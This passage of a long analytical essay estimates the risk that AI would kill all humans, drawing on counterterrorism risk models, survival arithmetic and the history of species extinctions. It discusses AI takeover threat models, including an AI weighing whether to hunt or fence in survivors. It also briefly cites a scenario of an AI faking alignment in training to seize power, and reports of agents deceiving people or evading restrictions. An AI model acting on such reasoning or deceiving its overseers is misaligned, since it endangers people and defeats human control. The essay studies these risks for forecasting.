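John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, expects superintelligent AI to kill either a small share of people or almost all of them. He puts the chance that it kills less than 1% of people at 63%, and the chance that it kills between 1% and 99% at only 8%. The remaining 29% covers extinction and worlds in which an AI keeps a tiny remnant of humanity in zoo-like conditions. These outcomes make up nearly four in five of the disasters that kill more than 1% of people. The superforecasters' medians in 2022 implied that only about one AI catastrophe in six would end in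 extinction.

Several tournament teams expected human resistance to help people survive. Levin agrees that humans would fight back, but thinks they would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also expects defences to fail suddenly. Hospitals hold down deaths in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. If armies, hospitals, power grids and factories all failed together, the people who relied on them would become far more vulnerable.

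This is a good reason to expect deaths to rise sharply once a society's defences fail, but a weaker reason to expect everyone to die. Subsistence farmers depend much less on hospitals and power grids than city dwellers do. Levin also compares an AI disaster to an airliner crash. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. But airline passengers sit in one cabin and experience nearly the same impact, while humans are scattered across the world. The comparison assumes that dispersal would not help, but the RAND team was trying to find out whether it would.

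### A separate argument for each step

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to separate these disputes. In their failure-mode analysis, they divide an AI disaster into stages and consider what could stop it at each one. In one illustrative sequence, an AI system starts a hazardous process, the process has serious effects in the real world, those effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, a global catastrophe follows, and the survivors fail to recover. Each transition needs its own evidence. For example, an AI's exceptional ability at mathematics is not evidence that the effects of its actions would spread through power grids and food supplies, or that nobody would survive.

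Permanent disempowerment could follow a different sequence, without any disaster. People hand over important decisions, lose their practical influence, and finally lose any realistic way to get it back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gives a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction, through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. This falls outside the RAND team's scenarios because nobody needs to plan or hide an extinction.

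Sienicki and Sienicki therefore divide the total probability of existential catastrophe into a branch that passes through a global catastrophe and a branch that does not. Applied to extinction alone, this gives

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given catastrophe) + P(extinction without a prior catastrophe).

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and, persuaded by the RAND study, only a 1% chance that it would kill everyone. Together these imply a 0.1% chance of extinction. Suppose she also gives a 5% chance of an AI takeover with few deaths, and a 20% chance that humans would eventually die out under AI rule. This adds 1 percentage point, for a total of 1.1%. Stronger evidence that people would survive pandemics and nuclear wars could lower that total by at most 0.1 percentage points.

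But someone who relies on the second branch also has to argue for each step. Researchers have worked out the early steps in some detail. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several such accounts, including one by Cotra in which an AI pretends during training to share its developers' aims, wins their trust and later seizes power. Researchers have described the later steps, from loss of control to catastrophe, only "in broad strokes", according to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*.

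One of those later steps is permanence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people's failure to recover for a finite period does not prove that they never will. The Observatory's claim that an AI could take unlimited time assumes that humans would not regain control in the meantime. If they had a 1% chance of doing so each year, the AI's rule would have only about a 1 in 1,100 chance of lasting the 700 years that the slow decline required. At 0.1% a year, it would have about a 1 in 2 chance. Those odds would depend less on the number of survivors than on whether any of them could still reach and disable the machines that kept the AI in power.

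## Risk analysis of adversaries that adapt

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials had to estimate the danger from terrorists, and the established methods came from the study of storms, earthquakes and nuclear reactors. Risk analysts disagreed about whether those methods would work against an adaptive adversary, one that observes defences, chooses how to attack and changes its plan when an attack fails. The resilience prior raises the same problem, because it is based on hazards that could do none of these things.

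### Estimates for reactors and for terrorists

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for systems such as nuclear reactors. They draw an event tree, which starts with a mishap and branches wherever something could work or fail. Suppose a reactor's main cooling pump fails once in 100 years, the backup pump fails to start one time in 50, and the operators fail to fix the problem one time in 20. The tree then gives an estimate of one serious accident every 100 × 50 × 20 = 100,000 years. Engineers can find most of these numbers by testing equipment, and publishing a pump's failure rate does not change it.

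Analysts adapted the method to terrorism with the formula

Risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, call the result a useful first indicator of the danger. The three-part formula for extinction by AI is similar in that it also multiplies the probabilities of successive steps.

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security used an event tree to assess the risk of terrorist attacks with 28 biological agents. Experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' decisions as well as for technical events. Two years later a committee of the US National Research Council advised the department not to use the assessment. The committee found mathematical errors, but its more basic objection was that the department had treated the decisions of intelligent people as random events. It thought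 the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input", so analysts should start with what terrorists want and what they can see of the defences, then work out what the terrorists would do. The department's probabilities described past events, but terrorists keep changing their tactics to exploit the weaknesses they find.

### How an estimate can defeat itself

In one of several invented examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011), experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defenders may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they may be too hard, so he carries out the third. The two attacks that the experts thought most likely have no chance of happening because the experts ranked them highest.

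A different attacker might know little about his own chances and attempt whatever the defenders think is most likely to succeed. Their ranking of possible attacks would then correctly predict his choice, even if they had drawn it up at random. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how the attacker uses it, a problem that doesn't arise with earthquakes.

Some teams in the 2022 tournament named places where people would probably survive an AI catastrophe. Naming these places does little harm, because an AI could find them on a population map. But a refuge that is safe only because nobody thinks of it becomes less safe as more people write about it. A high estimate of extinction risk can also make itself wrong by persuading governments to take precautions that lower the risk.

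Keeping the estimates secret does not fully solve the problem, because an attacker can do his own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks. Both sides know that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and that a successful attack on an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can reduce that to 100,000 at one target by concentrating on it, or to 200,000 at either target by protecting both. Since B looks better for the attacker, a conventional analysis would recommend protecting only B's target.

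But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that he learns it would fail and tries A instead. Their figures then give the following expected deaths.

| Defence | Attacker cannot investigate B | Attacker can investigate B |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Protect both targets | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The better defence depends on what the attacker can learn, which the defender may not know. Brown and Cox therefore recommend defences that work tolerably well whatever the attacker might know.

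They also argue that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both options, because he will call off attacks that he learns would fail. That is true of the number of attacks, but their figures don't support it for the number of deaths. An attacker who can investigate neither option chooses B and succeeds 60% of the time. If he can investigate both options, he attacks only when at least one would work. That happens 1 − (0.7 × 0.4) = 72% of the time, so he attacks less often but succeeds more often.

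Attackers also succeed more often if they can wait for a good opportunity. If the chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% each day, an attacker who waits for a chance of at least 50% will wait two days on average and succeed 75% of the time. One who waits for at least 90% will wait ten days on average and succeed 95% of the time. A period without attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety than an equally long period without a random disaster, because the attacker may be waiting for a better chance.

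Even a long record of attacks can mislead a defender. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attacks of type A have succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, so A seems to need the extra protection. But an elite group of attackers succeeded with 50% of their A attacks and 91% of their B attacks, and ordinary attackers with 5% and 10%. Type B was easier for both groups, but it looked harder because ordinary attackers had made nearly all the B attacks. If the defender strengthens the protection against A and the attackers switch to B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

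The survival of remote communities may be misleading for the same reason. They may have survived because they are hard to reach or because few capable adversaries have tried to reach them, and we cannot tell from the record how much each contributed.

### The case for keeping attack probabilities

Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilities even though they knew that terrorists adapt. In their view, a probability always expresses someone's degree of belief given what that person knows, so there is "no fundamental difference" between estimating the chance of an attack and that of a mechanical failure. Analysts can base their estimates on current defences and terrorists' current aims and abilities, then revise them when the defences change. For example, fitting airliners with countermeasures against shoulder-fired missiles might deter terrorists from using those missiles, and analysts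 should then lower the probability of such an attack.

They also point out that the alternative to numbers is often vague language. In 1951 US intelligence officers wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had in mind odds of 65%, but the State Department took the phrase to mean something much less likely. When Kent asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

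In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox reply that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. However hard an analyst tries to think like a terrorist, her estimate will leave out any weakness that the terrorist has found and she has never heard of. They also cite an evaluation of a US military program for predicting political crises. Simple models came close to the program's target of 80% accuracy, mostly by predicting that each country would carry on as before. Such a model misses every new outbreak of conflict and every end to one, and the resilience prior likewise misses breaks from the past.

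Brown and Cox's invented examples refute the claim that the usual formula always works, but they don't show how often it fails. Ezell and colleagues are right that a forecaster can give a probability for an adversary's choice, and anyone who estimates extinction risk from AI has to do so. Finding a basis for that probability is harder. A forecaster may reasonably give a 2% chance that nobody would survive an AI takeover, but only after considering what such an AI would want and be able to do, because she can't get the number from how often people have survived volcanoes.

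### Models in which the attacker chooses

*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) offers an alternative, the defender–attacker–defender model. The defender moves first, for example by stockpiling vaccines. The attacker then decides how to attack, and the defender responds with whatever is available. The model still uses probabilities for outcomes that neither side chooses: whether the attack goes as planned, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does. The paper demonstrates the model on a bioterrorism problem with made-up data.

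Parnell says in Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* that treating an adversary's decisions as chance events can misrank risks and may underestimate them. He and his co-authors still consider conventional methods important for judging an adversary's capabilities, the vulnerability of possible targets and the consequences of an attack.

Gerald Brown, who wrote the critique with Cox, had earlier developed a related model with two colleagues. Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, state exactly what each side is trying to do:

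minimise over defences → maximise over attacks → minimise over responses: expected damage.

The defender prepares first, the attacker sees the preparations and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage as far as possible. Knowing this, the defender chooses the preparations that leave the least damage at the end. This calculation produces the probability of each attack, so analysts do not have to supply it beforehand.

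Their numerical example includes two affordable defences and three possible attacks. The table gives the expected damage in arbitrary units, after the defender's response.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper defence | 9 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Dearer defence | 6 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Suppose experts think Attack 2 is 80% likely and the other attacks 10% each. The average damage is then 5.6 units with the cheaper defence and 6.45 with the more expensive one, so the cheaper defence seems better on both price and average damage. But an attacker who sees the cheaper defence will choose Attack 1 and do 9 units of damage, while the most an attacker could do against the more expensive defence is 6.5.

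These models can overstate the attacker's abilities. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does, which makes its damage estimate a cautious upper limit. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* also describes the approach as very conservative, because it prepares the defender for the worst possible attack. That is sensible when choosing defences, but a forecaster who assumed the worst possible AI would overestimate the probability of extinction.

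Standard game theory assumes that each side knows a great deal about the other's aims and beliefs. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, consider this assumption unrealistic because terrorists hide theirs. In their method, the defender assigns probabilities to the different aims and beliefs the attacker might have, then works out his best choice in each case. The probability of a particular attack is the total probability of the cases in which he would choose it. In their example, an official deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights assigns an 80% probability to the terrorists being of one kind and 20% to their being of another, with different aims and beliefs.

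The attacker may also try to predict the defender, who may in turn try to predict that prediction. Rios and Rios Insua stop this regress when the defender has no more information to add. Researchers have since applied the method to piracy and cybersecurity, according to *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025), though it needs a lot of computing. *Defender‐Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism* (2016) relaxes the assumption that attackers always choose whatever best serves their aims.

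This approach suits AI fairly well, because a forecaster can assign probabilities to an AI that wants everyone dead, one that wants resources and one that is indifferent. But she can include only the kinds of AI she has thought of. The three-move models are also limited because the defender always moves last. Brown and colleagues note that analysts could add more moves, although the calculations quickly become difficult. In a model of extinction risk, an extra move by the attacker can matter more than anything else.

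### When the shock comes back

Suppose a disaster leaves a hundred isolated groups of people, and each has only a 5% chance of surviving the next shock, independently of the others. The chance that at least one group survives is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

Each group will almost certainly die, yet the species will almost certainly survive. This is the argument from dispersal at its most impressive.

Now suppose the shock returns and each surviving group again has a 5% chance. A group survives k rounds with probability 0.05^k, so the chance that at least one group is still alive is

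1 − (1 − 0.05^k)^100.

The chance that somebody survives is about 22% after two rounds and 1% after three. More groups would help only a little, because each extra round multiplies the number needed by about 20. For a 99% chance that somebody survives, humanity would need 90 groups for one round, about 1,800 for two and about 37,000 for three.

The reassuring result assumed that there was a single shock and that the groups' fates were independent. As in the earlier calculation for survivors of a nuclear war, a danger that all the groups share limits how much protection having many groups can give. If half of all shocks were certain to kill everyone, the chance that anyone survived a shock could not exceed 50%.

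However, the repeated example assumes that surviving the first round doesn't make a group more likely to survive the second, which is too pessimistic for most natural hazards. A group that survives an epidemic because it lives on an island will still live there when the epidemic returns. The next table shows how the chance that at least one of the hundred groups is alive depends on the chance that a survivor of the first round also survives each later round.

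| Chance of surviving each later round | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 92% | 72% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 22% | 1% |
| 1% | 99.4% | 5% | 0.05% |

In the top row, whatever saved the survivors once keeps saving them, so repetition does no further harm. A natural hazard that always strikes in the same way would be near this row. An adaptive adversary could lower the survivors' chances toward those in the rows below by finding out why its first method missed them and choosing another. If it learned where they were, it might even reduce their chances below the original 5%.

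The time between shocks also matters. If the survivors could refill all hundred places before the next shock, their chance of surviving each round would stay at 99.4%, and they would survive three rounds about 98% of the time. Early humans may have recovered this fully, since they had thousands of years between large eruptions, but an adversary has a reason to strike again before its victims recover.

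The National Research Council's committee recommended that the Department of Homeland Security stop modelling repeated attacks, partly because it thought a first attack would change every assumption and number in the analysis. For the same reason, nobody should expect the 5% used here to stay the same in every round, and the survivors would be learning as well as the adversary.

### Costs, ignorance and human countermoves

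A real adversary would have limits that the repeated example leaves out. It must find each group, reach it and keep its own machines running in the meantime, which is one of the four capabilities that the RAND team thought an AI would need. Suppose the adversary had an even chance of breaking down after the first round, and again after the second. The chance that somebody survived all the rounds that took place, up to three, would be

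0.5 × 99.4% + 0.25 × 22% + 0.25 × 1% ≈ 56%.

A modest chance that the adversary fails between rounds would help the survivors more than doubling the number of groups, which would raise their chance of surviving three rounds only from about 1.2% to 2.5%. People could improve their odds further if they were able to sabotage the adversary's power supply or factories.

The adversary may also lack information that the defender has, although Brown and Cox emphasise what an attacker might know and a defender might not. A band of survivors knows where it is, how much food it has and which routes it uses. An adversary that had destroyed the phone network would have lost one of the best ways to find them. It would also have trouble confirming that nobody was left, since a search that found no one could have covered the wrong places. However, a takeover with few deaths might leave the adversary in control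 of working satellites, cameras and records, with plenty of time to use them.

Defenders can sometimes adapt with less effort than attackers. Suppose an attack must get past three independent barriers that each stop nine attempts in ten, so that one attempt in a thousand succeeds. If the attacker makes a hundred times as many attempts, the defenders can cancel the advantage by adding two more barriers of the same quality. This favors a society that can still build barriers, but only if the barriers are independent. An attacker who found a weakness shared by all five could get past them at once. After a collapse, a few scattered groups would probably be unable to build such barriers or warn one another.

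*Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2018) lists several ways an adversary can respond to a new defence. It can change its tactics or target, hide from the defence, avoid it, attack it directly, or put up with it and carry on. An AI that controlled almost everything might similarly put up with a few survivors.

Evaluations in 2026 found that AI agents could pursue goals through software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours, and that some agents deceived people or got around restrictions to reach those goals. Those agents ran on computers that people powered and could turn off. They were far from being an adversary that could pursue survivors around the world for years without human help.

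### Whether an AI would pursue harmless survivors

The argument from motive, which several tournament teams made, is that an AI would gain nothing by hunting down remote villagers. As the adversary models suggest, this depends on a comparison of costs and benefits. An AI that cared only about its own goals would pursue a group if

An AI adversary has reason to find and kill a group of people when the expected harm from the group, plus the value of what the group holds, exceeds the resources needed to do so. The expected harm is the chance that the group ever harms the AI multiplied by the size of that harm.

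Suppose, in invented units, that a group of people has a one in a million chance of ever doing 1 million units of harm to an AI, that its land is worth 1 unit to the AI, and that killing the group would use 10 units of resources. The AI would gain only 2 units, 1 from the land and 1 from the expected harm avoided, so it leaves the group alone. If better robots cut the resources needed to 1 unit, the same AI, with the same goals, would pursue the group. It would also do so at the original 10 units if it stood to lose 100 million units instead of 1 million, so an AI with a whole planet to lose might take even a tiny threat seriously.

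Instead of killing the group, the AI could watch it or fence it in. If that took half a unit, it would usually make more sense than using 1 unit to kill everyone. The people would be alive, but they would have lost control of their future. The argument from motive is therefore most convincing for groups that have nothing the AI wants and that it can easily prevent from ever becoming a threat.

The National Research Council points out that the worst-case models of terrorism assume the attacker wants to maximise the same harm that the defender wants to minimise. If the attacker has some other aim, the defender does better. Similarly, an AI that wanted something other than human deaths would generally kill fewer people than an equally capable one that wanted everyone dead. But as some tournament teams pointed out, an AI with another aim could still kill everyone as a side effect.

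To keep these possibilities apart, a forecaster can split the chance that nobody survives a takeover:

P(no survivors) = P(AI pursues everyone) × P(it succeeds) + P(it does not pursue everyone) × P(it kills everyone anyway).

Suppose she gives a 20% chance that the AI would pursue everyone, a 50% chance that such a pursuit would succeed, and a 5% chance that an AI that didn't pursue everyone would still kill everyone as a side effect. Her total risk of extinction is then (20% × 50%) + (80% × 5%) = 14%. If the argument from motive fully convinced her, the chance of pursuit would fall to zero, but the total would fall only to 5%. The total would also be 5% if she instead accepted a strong argument from dispersal and cut the chance that pursuit would succeed from 50% to 5%.

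Past human survival is evidence, at most, about whether the AI would succeed and whether people could live through its side effects. Whether the AI would pursue everyone depends instead on its goals and the effort and resources needed to act on them. A forecaster who relies on the argument from motive therefore needs evidence about AI for that part of her estimate.

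## Species displaced or eradicated by more capable ones

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the worried participants compared AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species, since many large mammals died out after humans reached their part of the world. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked both groups when AI's power over people would match the power people held over other species in 2023. The comparison gives forecasters an alternative to the record of human survival, with a reference class of species that met a more capable one, usually *Homo sapiens*.

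### Neanderthals and large mammals

Neanderthals are the closest case because no other species in the class was as similar to modern humans. They originated in Eurasia around 400,000 years ago and probably disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across the continent. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* sorts the proposed explanations into four groups, which can overlap: the weakness of small populations, environmental change, competition with modern humans, and interbreeding with them.

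Climate alone is a poor explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* estimates how much land had a climate that suited them. Around the time they disappeared, the area was about as small as it had been 65,000, 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and they had survived all three times. The main difference the last time may have been that modern humans were present, although the area had also failed to recover fully between cold periods. In the simulations of Ice Age Europe reported in *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026), the climate rarely drove the Neanderthals extinct unless the incoming human population grew large.

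Inbreeding doesn't explain every case either. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) reports on DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago. Although the population died out soon afterwards, almost none of these Neanderthals had closely related parents. Benjamin Peter, one of the geneticists who studied them, said the population "does not seem to be dying out".

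Modern humans could have displaced Neanderthals without a war. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* notes that nobody has substantiated direct fighting between the two species, but that two species with the same way of life can't share a uniform environment indefinitely. If repeated small groups of migrants instead absorbed the Neanderthals by interbreeding with them, forecasters can learn little about AI from the case, because AI cannot interbreed with humans. Sahlins and Osborne (2026), in *News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties*, warn that theories of Neanderthal extinction often reflect their proponents' fears, which is a reason to distrust any version that fits the AI debate too neatly.

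The losses among large animals were far greater. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more on average, and only 11 of them survived to the year 1000. The extinct species include mammoths, giant ground sloths and several kinds of rhinoceros. Australia lost every land animal that weighed 50 kilograms or more. Africa and southern Asia, where large animals had lived alongside humans and their relatives the longest, lost the fewest.

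Researchers have argued for more than 200 years about whether the climate or humans killed these animals. Supporters of a climatic cause point to abrupt warming between 56,000 and 12,000 years ago, and to longer dry periods in some regions. Mammoths and other cold-adapted species did lose habitat as the ice sheets retreated. Svenning and colleagues reply that earlier glacial cycles were just as severe without killing large animals selectively, and that most of the lost species lived in temperate or tropical places. The timing also differs from place to place in a way that roughly follows human settlement:

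| Region | When most of the large animals disappeared |
|---|---|
| Australia and New Guinea | 60,000–40,000 years ago |
| North and South America | from 20,000–15,000 years ago, with some survivors until 7,000–5,000 years ago |
| Madagascar | about 1,000 years ago |
| New Zealand | about 600 years ago |

Other studies support them. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared extinctions country by country and found them strongly linked to the history of human settlement. Jens-Christian Svenning worked on both papers, so they are not fully independent. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* used 659 dated fossils and found no link between the extinctions there and the climate. Some local evidence still fits a climatic cause, such as in south-eastern Brazil,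 where spores of fungi that grow on dung became rarer as the climate grew wetter. But the case for humans as the main cause is now strong, and a changing climate could have made the animals more vulnerable to them.

The Australian extinctions came about 13,500 years after people arrived, so the process could be too slow for anyone to notice. If a population of a million large, slow-breeding animals can grow by at most 3% a year and hunters kill 4% a year, it shrinks by about 1% a year and is gone in roughly 1,400 years. This can happen without any hunter intending it, as long as people can live on other food and keep killing the rare animals when they meet them.

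These animals also had excellent records of survival. Elephants and their relatives had lived in North America continuously for 16 million years. The ten-to-one standard that gave a bound of 1 in 87,000 a year for *Homo sapiens* would have put their yearly risk of dying out there below about 1 in 7 million. They disappeared from the continent within several thousand years of people arriving. Their long record was good evidence that they could survive ice ages, but almost no evidence that they could survive human hunters.

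### Recorded extinctions since 1500

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) records extinctions from recent centuries in its Red List, the standard record of how close species are to extinction. *A Portrait of Extinction*, redlist's guide to software for analysing the list, counts 951 extinct species in 2026, 806 of them animals. *2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct* (Fräßdorf, 2026) gives the number of species assessed as 175,909, so about 0.5% of them have died out.

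That figure is a minimum. The IUCN is slow to declare a species extinct, because a mistake could end protection for animals that are still alive. A reader who replied to *How many species has humanity driven extinct?* (Raemon, 2025) found another 1,381 species that the IUCN thought were probably extinct. Adding them would bring the share to about 1.3%. A further 49,505 species, or 28% of those assessed, are threatened, and a species can take centuries to disappear after the damage that dooms it.

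Most of the species wiped out lived in very few places. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) found that 102 genera (groups of closely related species) had disappeared since 1500, or 0.45% of those assessed. Of the lost genera, 76% had lived only on islands, compared with about 20% of all species. If genera divide in the same proportion as species, an island genus was about 13 times as likely to die out as a mainland one. Many of the mainland losses were in rivers and lakes, which isolate their inhabitants much as islands do.

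On islands, animals that people had brought with them, such as rats, cats and pigs, usually caused the extinctions. On continents, habitat loss mattered more, according to a second study by the same two biologists, reported in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025).

Peh and Bird (2026), in *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction*, reviewed the IUCN's entries for 981 species that were extinct or survived only in captivity. Introduced species were the sole cause in 9% of cases and played a definite or possible part in another 26%. The rest had other causes, such as farming, logging, hunting and dams. These shares are uncertain. Peh and Bird note that researchers know the cause of only about a quarter of extinctions, and that when one team reanalysed another's data, the share linked to introduced species rose from 2% to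 25%.

The lists don't record intent, but few of these causes involve a wish to exterminate anything. Even people who hunted a species to extinction generally wanted meat, skins or feathers. The thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, is a partial exception, because the Tasmanian government paid a bounty for each thylacine killed, to protect sheep.

### Deliberate eradication

People have eradicated only two diseases in the wild: smallpox, which last spread naturally in Somalia in 1977, and rinderpest, a cattle disease that the world's governments declared extinct in 2011. The smallpox campaign is the best example of a successful worldwide hunt for the last survivors. Health workers searched for each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it until the virus could no longer spread. It helped greatly that the virus infected only humans, that it produced an obvious rash, and that a single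 vaccination gave long protection. Nearly every government cooperated, including both sides in the Cold War. The eradicators chose to keep some of the virus, which still exists in two laboratories, one American and one Russian.

The World Health Organization's first campaign to eradicate malaria, from 1955 to 1969, failed. It relied mainly on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT and treating patients with chloroquine. Several dozen countries got rid of malaria, but the campaign barely reached most of tropical Africa, where the disease was worst. Mosquitoes evolved resistance to DDT, the parasite evolved resistance to chloroquine, and governments lost interest in funding the work. Humans had far more resources and could plan, but the mosquitoes and parasites survived because they were numerous, varied and quick to breed. Humans breed far more slowly than mosquitoes, but they can invent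 a new defence in weeks without having to wait for a useful mutation.

Eradication works much better on islands. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) collects records of 1,550 attempts to remove introduced animals, nearly all of them mammals, from 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. Of the 1,227 completed attempts in which the animals did not later return, 88% succeeded. The rate was 82% on inhabited islands. More than half of the attempts targeted rats, usually with poison, while hunters killed many of the goats.

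The 88% success rate needs some correction because in another 167 cases the animals came back after people had removed them. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to about 78%. Spatz and colleagues add that people tend not to report failures. The islands were also often tiny. At least half of the successful rat eradications covered about 10 hectares (14 football pitches) or less.

Still, the record shows what persistence can do. Suppose a species lives on 100 islands and each attempt to clear an island has an 88% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of clearing every island at the first try is

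0.88^100 ≈ 1 in 360,000.

If the eradicators can make up to three attempts on each island, the chance that any one island holds out is 0.12³, or about 0.17%, and the chance of clearing all of them is

(1 − 0.12³)^100 ≈ 84%.

Real eradication campaigns work this way. Spatz and colleagues describe failures as lessons that helped later attempts succeed, and after people developed better poisons in the 1970s, they moved on to larger islands. But the calculation assumes that no animals swim back, that an island is no harder to clear after a failed attempt, and that rats on one island can't learn from what happened to rats on another. Human survivors could return to cleared areas, become harder to kill after a failed attempt, and learn from one another, unless their enemy had isolated each group.

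### Extinction without a search

Deliberately eradicating a species requires finding the last individual, but most recorded extinctions happened without such a search, because people or the animals they brought changed a species' habitat until it could no longer survive there. Fräßdorf gives the example of a small snail that lived only in Lake Pețea, a lake in Romania fed by warm springs. People pumped out so much groundwater that the lake almost dried up in 2014, and the last captive snail died two years later. Another snail species disappeared from its only known site, near Barcelona, probably because of port development and construction for the 1992 Olympics. The people who did this work were not trying to eradicate either species and may not have known that they existed.

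Of the harm that introduced species do to native ones, 27% comes from changes to the ecosystem, 24% from competition and 18% from predation, according to *Biological invasions on islands*, a summary by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity. These shares cover all harm, not just extinctions. Peh and Bird find that predators have caused many more recorded extinctions than competitors have.

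Dispersal protects a species from changes of this kind only if they spare some of the places where it lives. Suppose an expanding industry uses 1% of the world's land and doubles its share every 20 years. It takes up half the land after about 113 years and all of it after about 133. A species that lived everywhere would still have half its range 20 years before losing all of it. Its wide range would delay its extinction by more than a century, which helps if somebody uses the time to stop the expansion. Greenblatt fears this kind of expansion by industry after an AI takeover.

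Nothing humans have done so far has reached every habitat in this way, so a snail confined to a single lake is a much more typical victim than the pigeon. But a wide range has sometimes failed to protect a species from a threat that could spread just as widely. The brush-tailed bettong, a small marsupial, once lived across much of southern and eastern Australia. It probably died out in the 1920s, after foxes, cats and farming had spread through its range.

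### Objections to the comparison

Sceptics can point out that nearly all assessed species have survived five centuries of global trade, industrial farming and a sixteenfold rise in the human population. The survivors include almost every species that is abundant, lives on several continents and eats many kinds of food. Humans fit that description better than any other large animal. They are unlike species with small ranges, such as a snail in a Romanian lake, and Wiens and Saban warn against extrapolating from islands to the mainland without careful justification.

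This is a good argument against using the full list of recorded extinctions as evidence of danger, but it works less well against the older cases. Svenning and colleagues emphasise that many of the large mammals that died out were generalists in climate, habitat and diet. They shared large size, which usually goes with slow breeding, and humans are also large and breed slowly. Of 139 large mammal species that survived, more than 90% went through severe declines, and about 47% of living mammal species that weigh 10 kilograms or more are now threatened. But no mammoth population came anywhere near the human population of eight billion, and no mammoths could store food, build shelters or farm.

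Humans differ from displaced species in both numbers and abilities, and the abilities may matter more. Mammoths could not negotiate with hunters, organise a defence across a continent or work out why their herds were shrinking. Neanderthals could perhaps do some of this within a small group, but nobody has found signs that they coordinated over long distances. Humans can do all of it. They are also the only species in the reference class with any say in the goals of its potential successor, because they are building the AI and can choose what to train it for, test it, and decide not to deploy it.

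That advantage is largest before an AI takes control. In the three-part formula, it mainly lowers the middle factor, the chance of a disaster or takeover, and does much less to improve people's chances of surviving a takeover that has already happened. Choosing a newcomer for a purpose also doesn't guarantee that it will stick to that purpose. People brought the rosy wolfsnail, a predator, to several Pacific islands, expecting it to control another introduced snail. It ate the native snails instead and, Peh and Bird report, wiped out 51 species of them in less than ten years. Engineers have far more influence over an AI than anyone had over the wolfsnail, which nobody designed, but they could also be wrong about what it will do.

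If an AI did take over, its aims would still greatly affect whether humans survived. Wild aurochs are extinct, but their descendants survive in huge numbers as cattle because humans found them useful. Europe's beaver population has grown more than 160-fold since the 1960s, after people began to tolerate beavers. In Australia, the numbat, a small marsupial, has recovered from about 300 animals in the late 1970s to between 2,000 and 3,000 because people control the cats and foxes that eat it, though it still occupies only about 0.04% of its former range. These animals survive because of what humans want, and they have no power over the decision. Similar treatment by an AI would save humanity from extinction but leave it permanently under the AI's control.

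A simpler objection to the eradication campaigns is that they were local or targeted microbes. Teams that clear rats from an island arrive by ship or helicopter from a mainland that those rats cannot affect. Nobody has removed rats from a continent. The only worldwide successes were against two viruses that could not last long outside hosts that people could vaccinate. A forecaster who uses the 88% as an estimate of an AI's chance of eradicating humanity would be ignoring the hardest part, which is doing it everywhere.

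### Choosing and weighting reference classes

Both sides can find a reference class that supports the answer they expect. The table's mammal count comes from *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*.

| Reference class | Share that died out | Period |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* facing natural hazards | None | At least 200,000 years |
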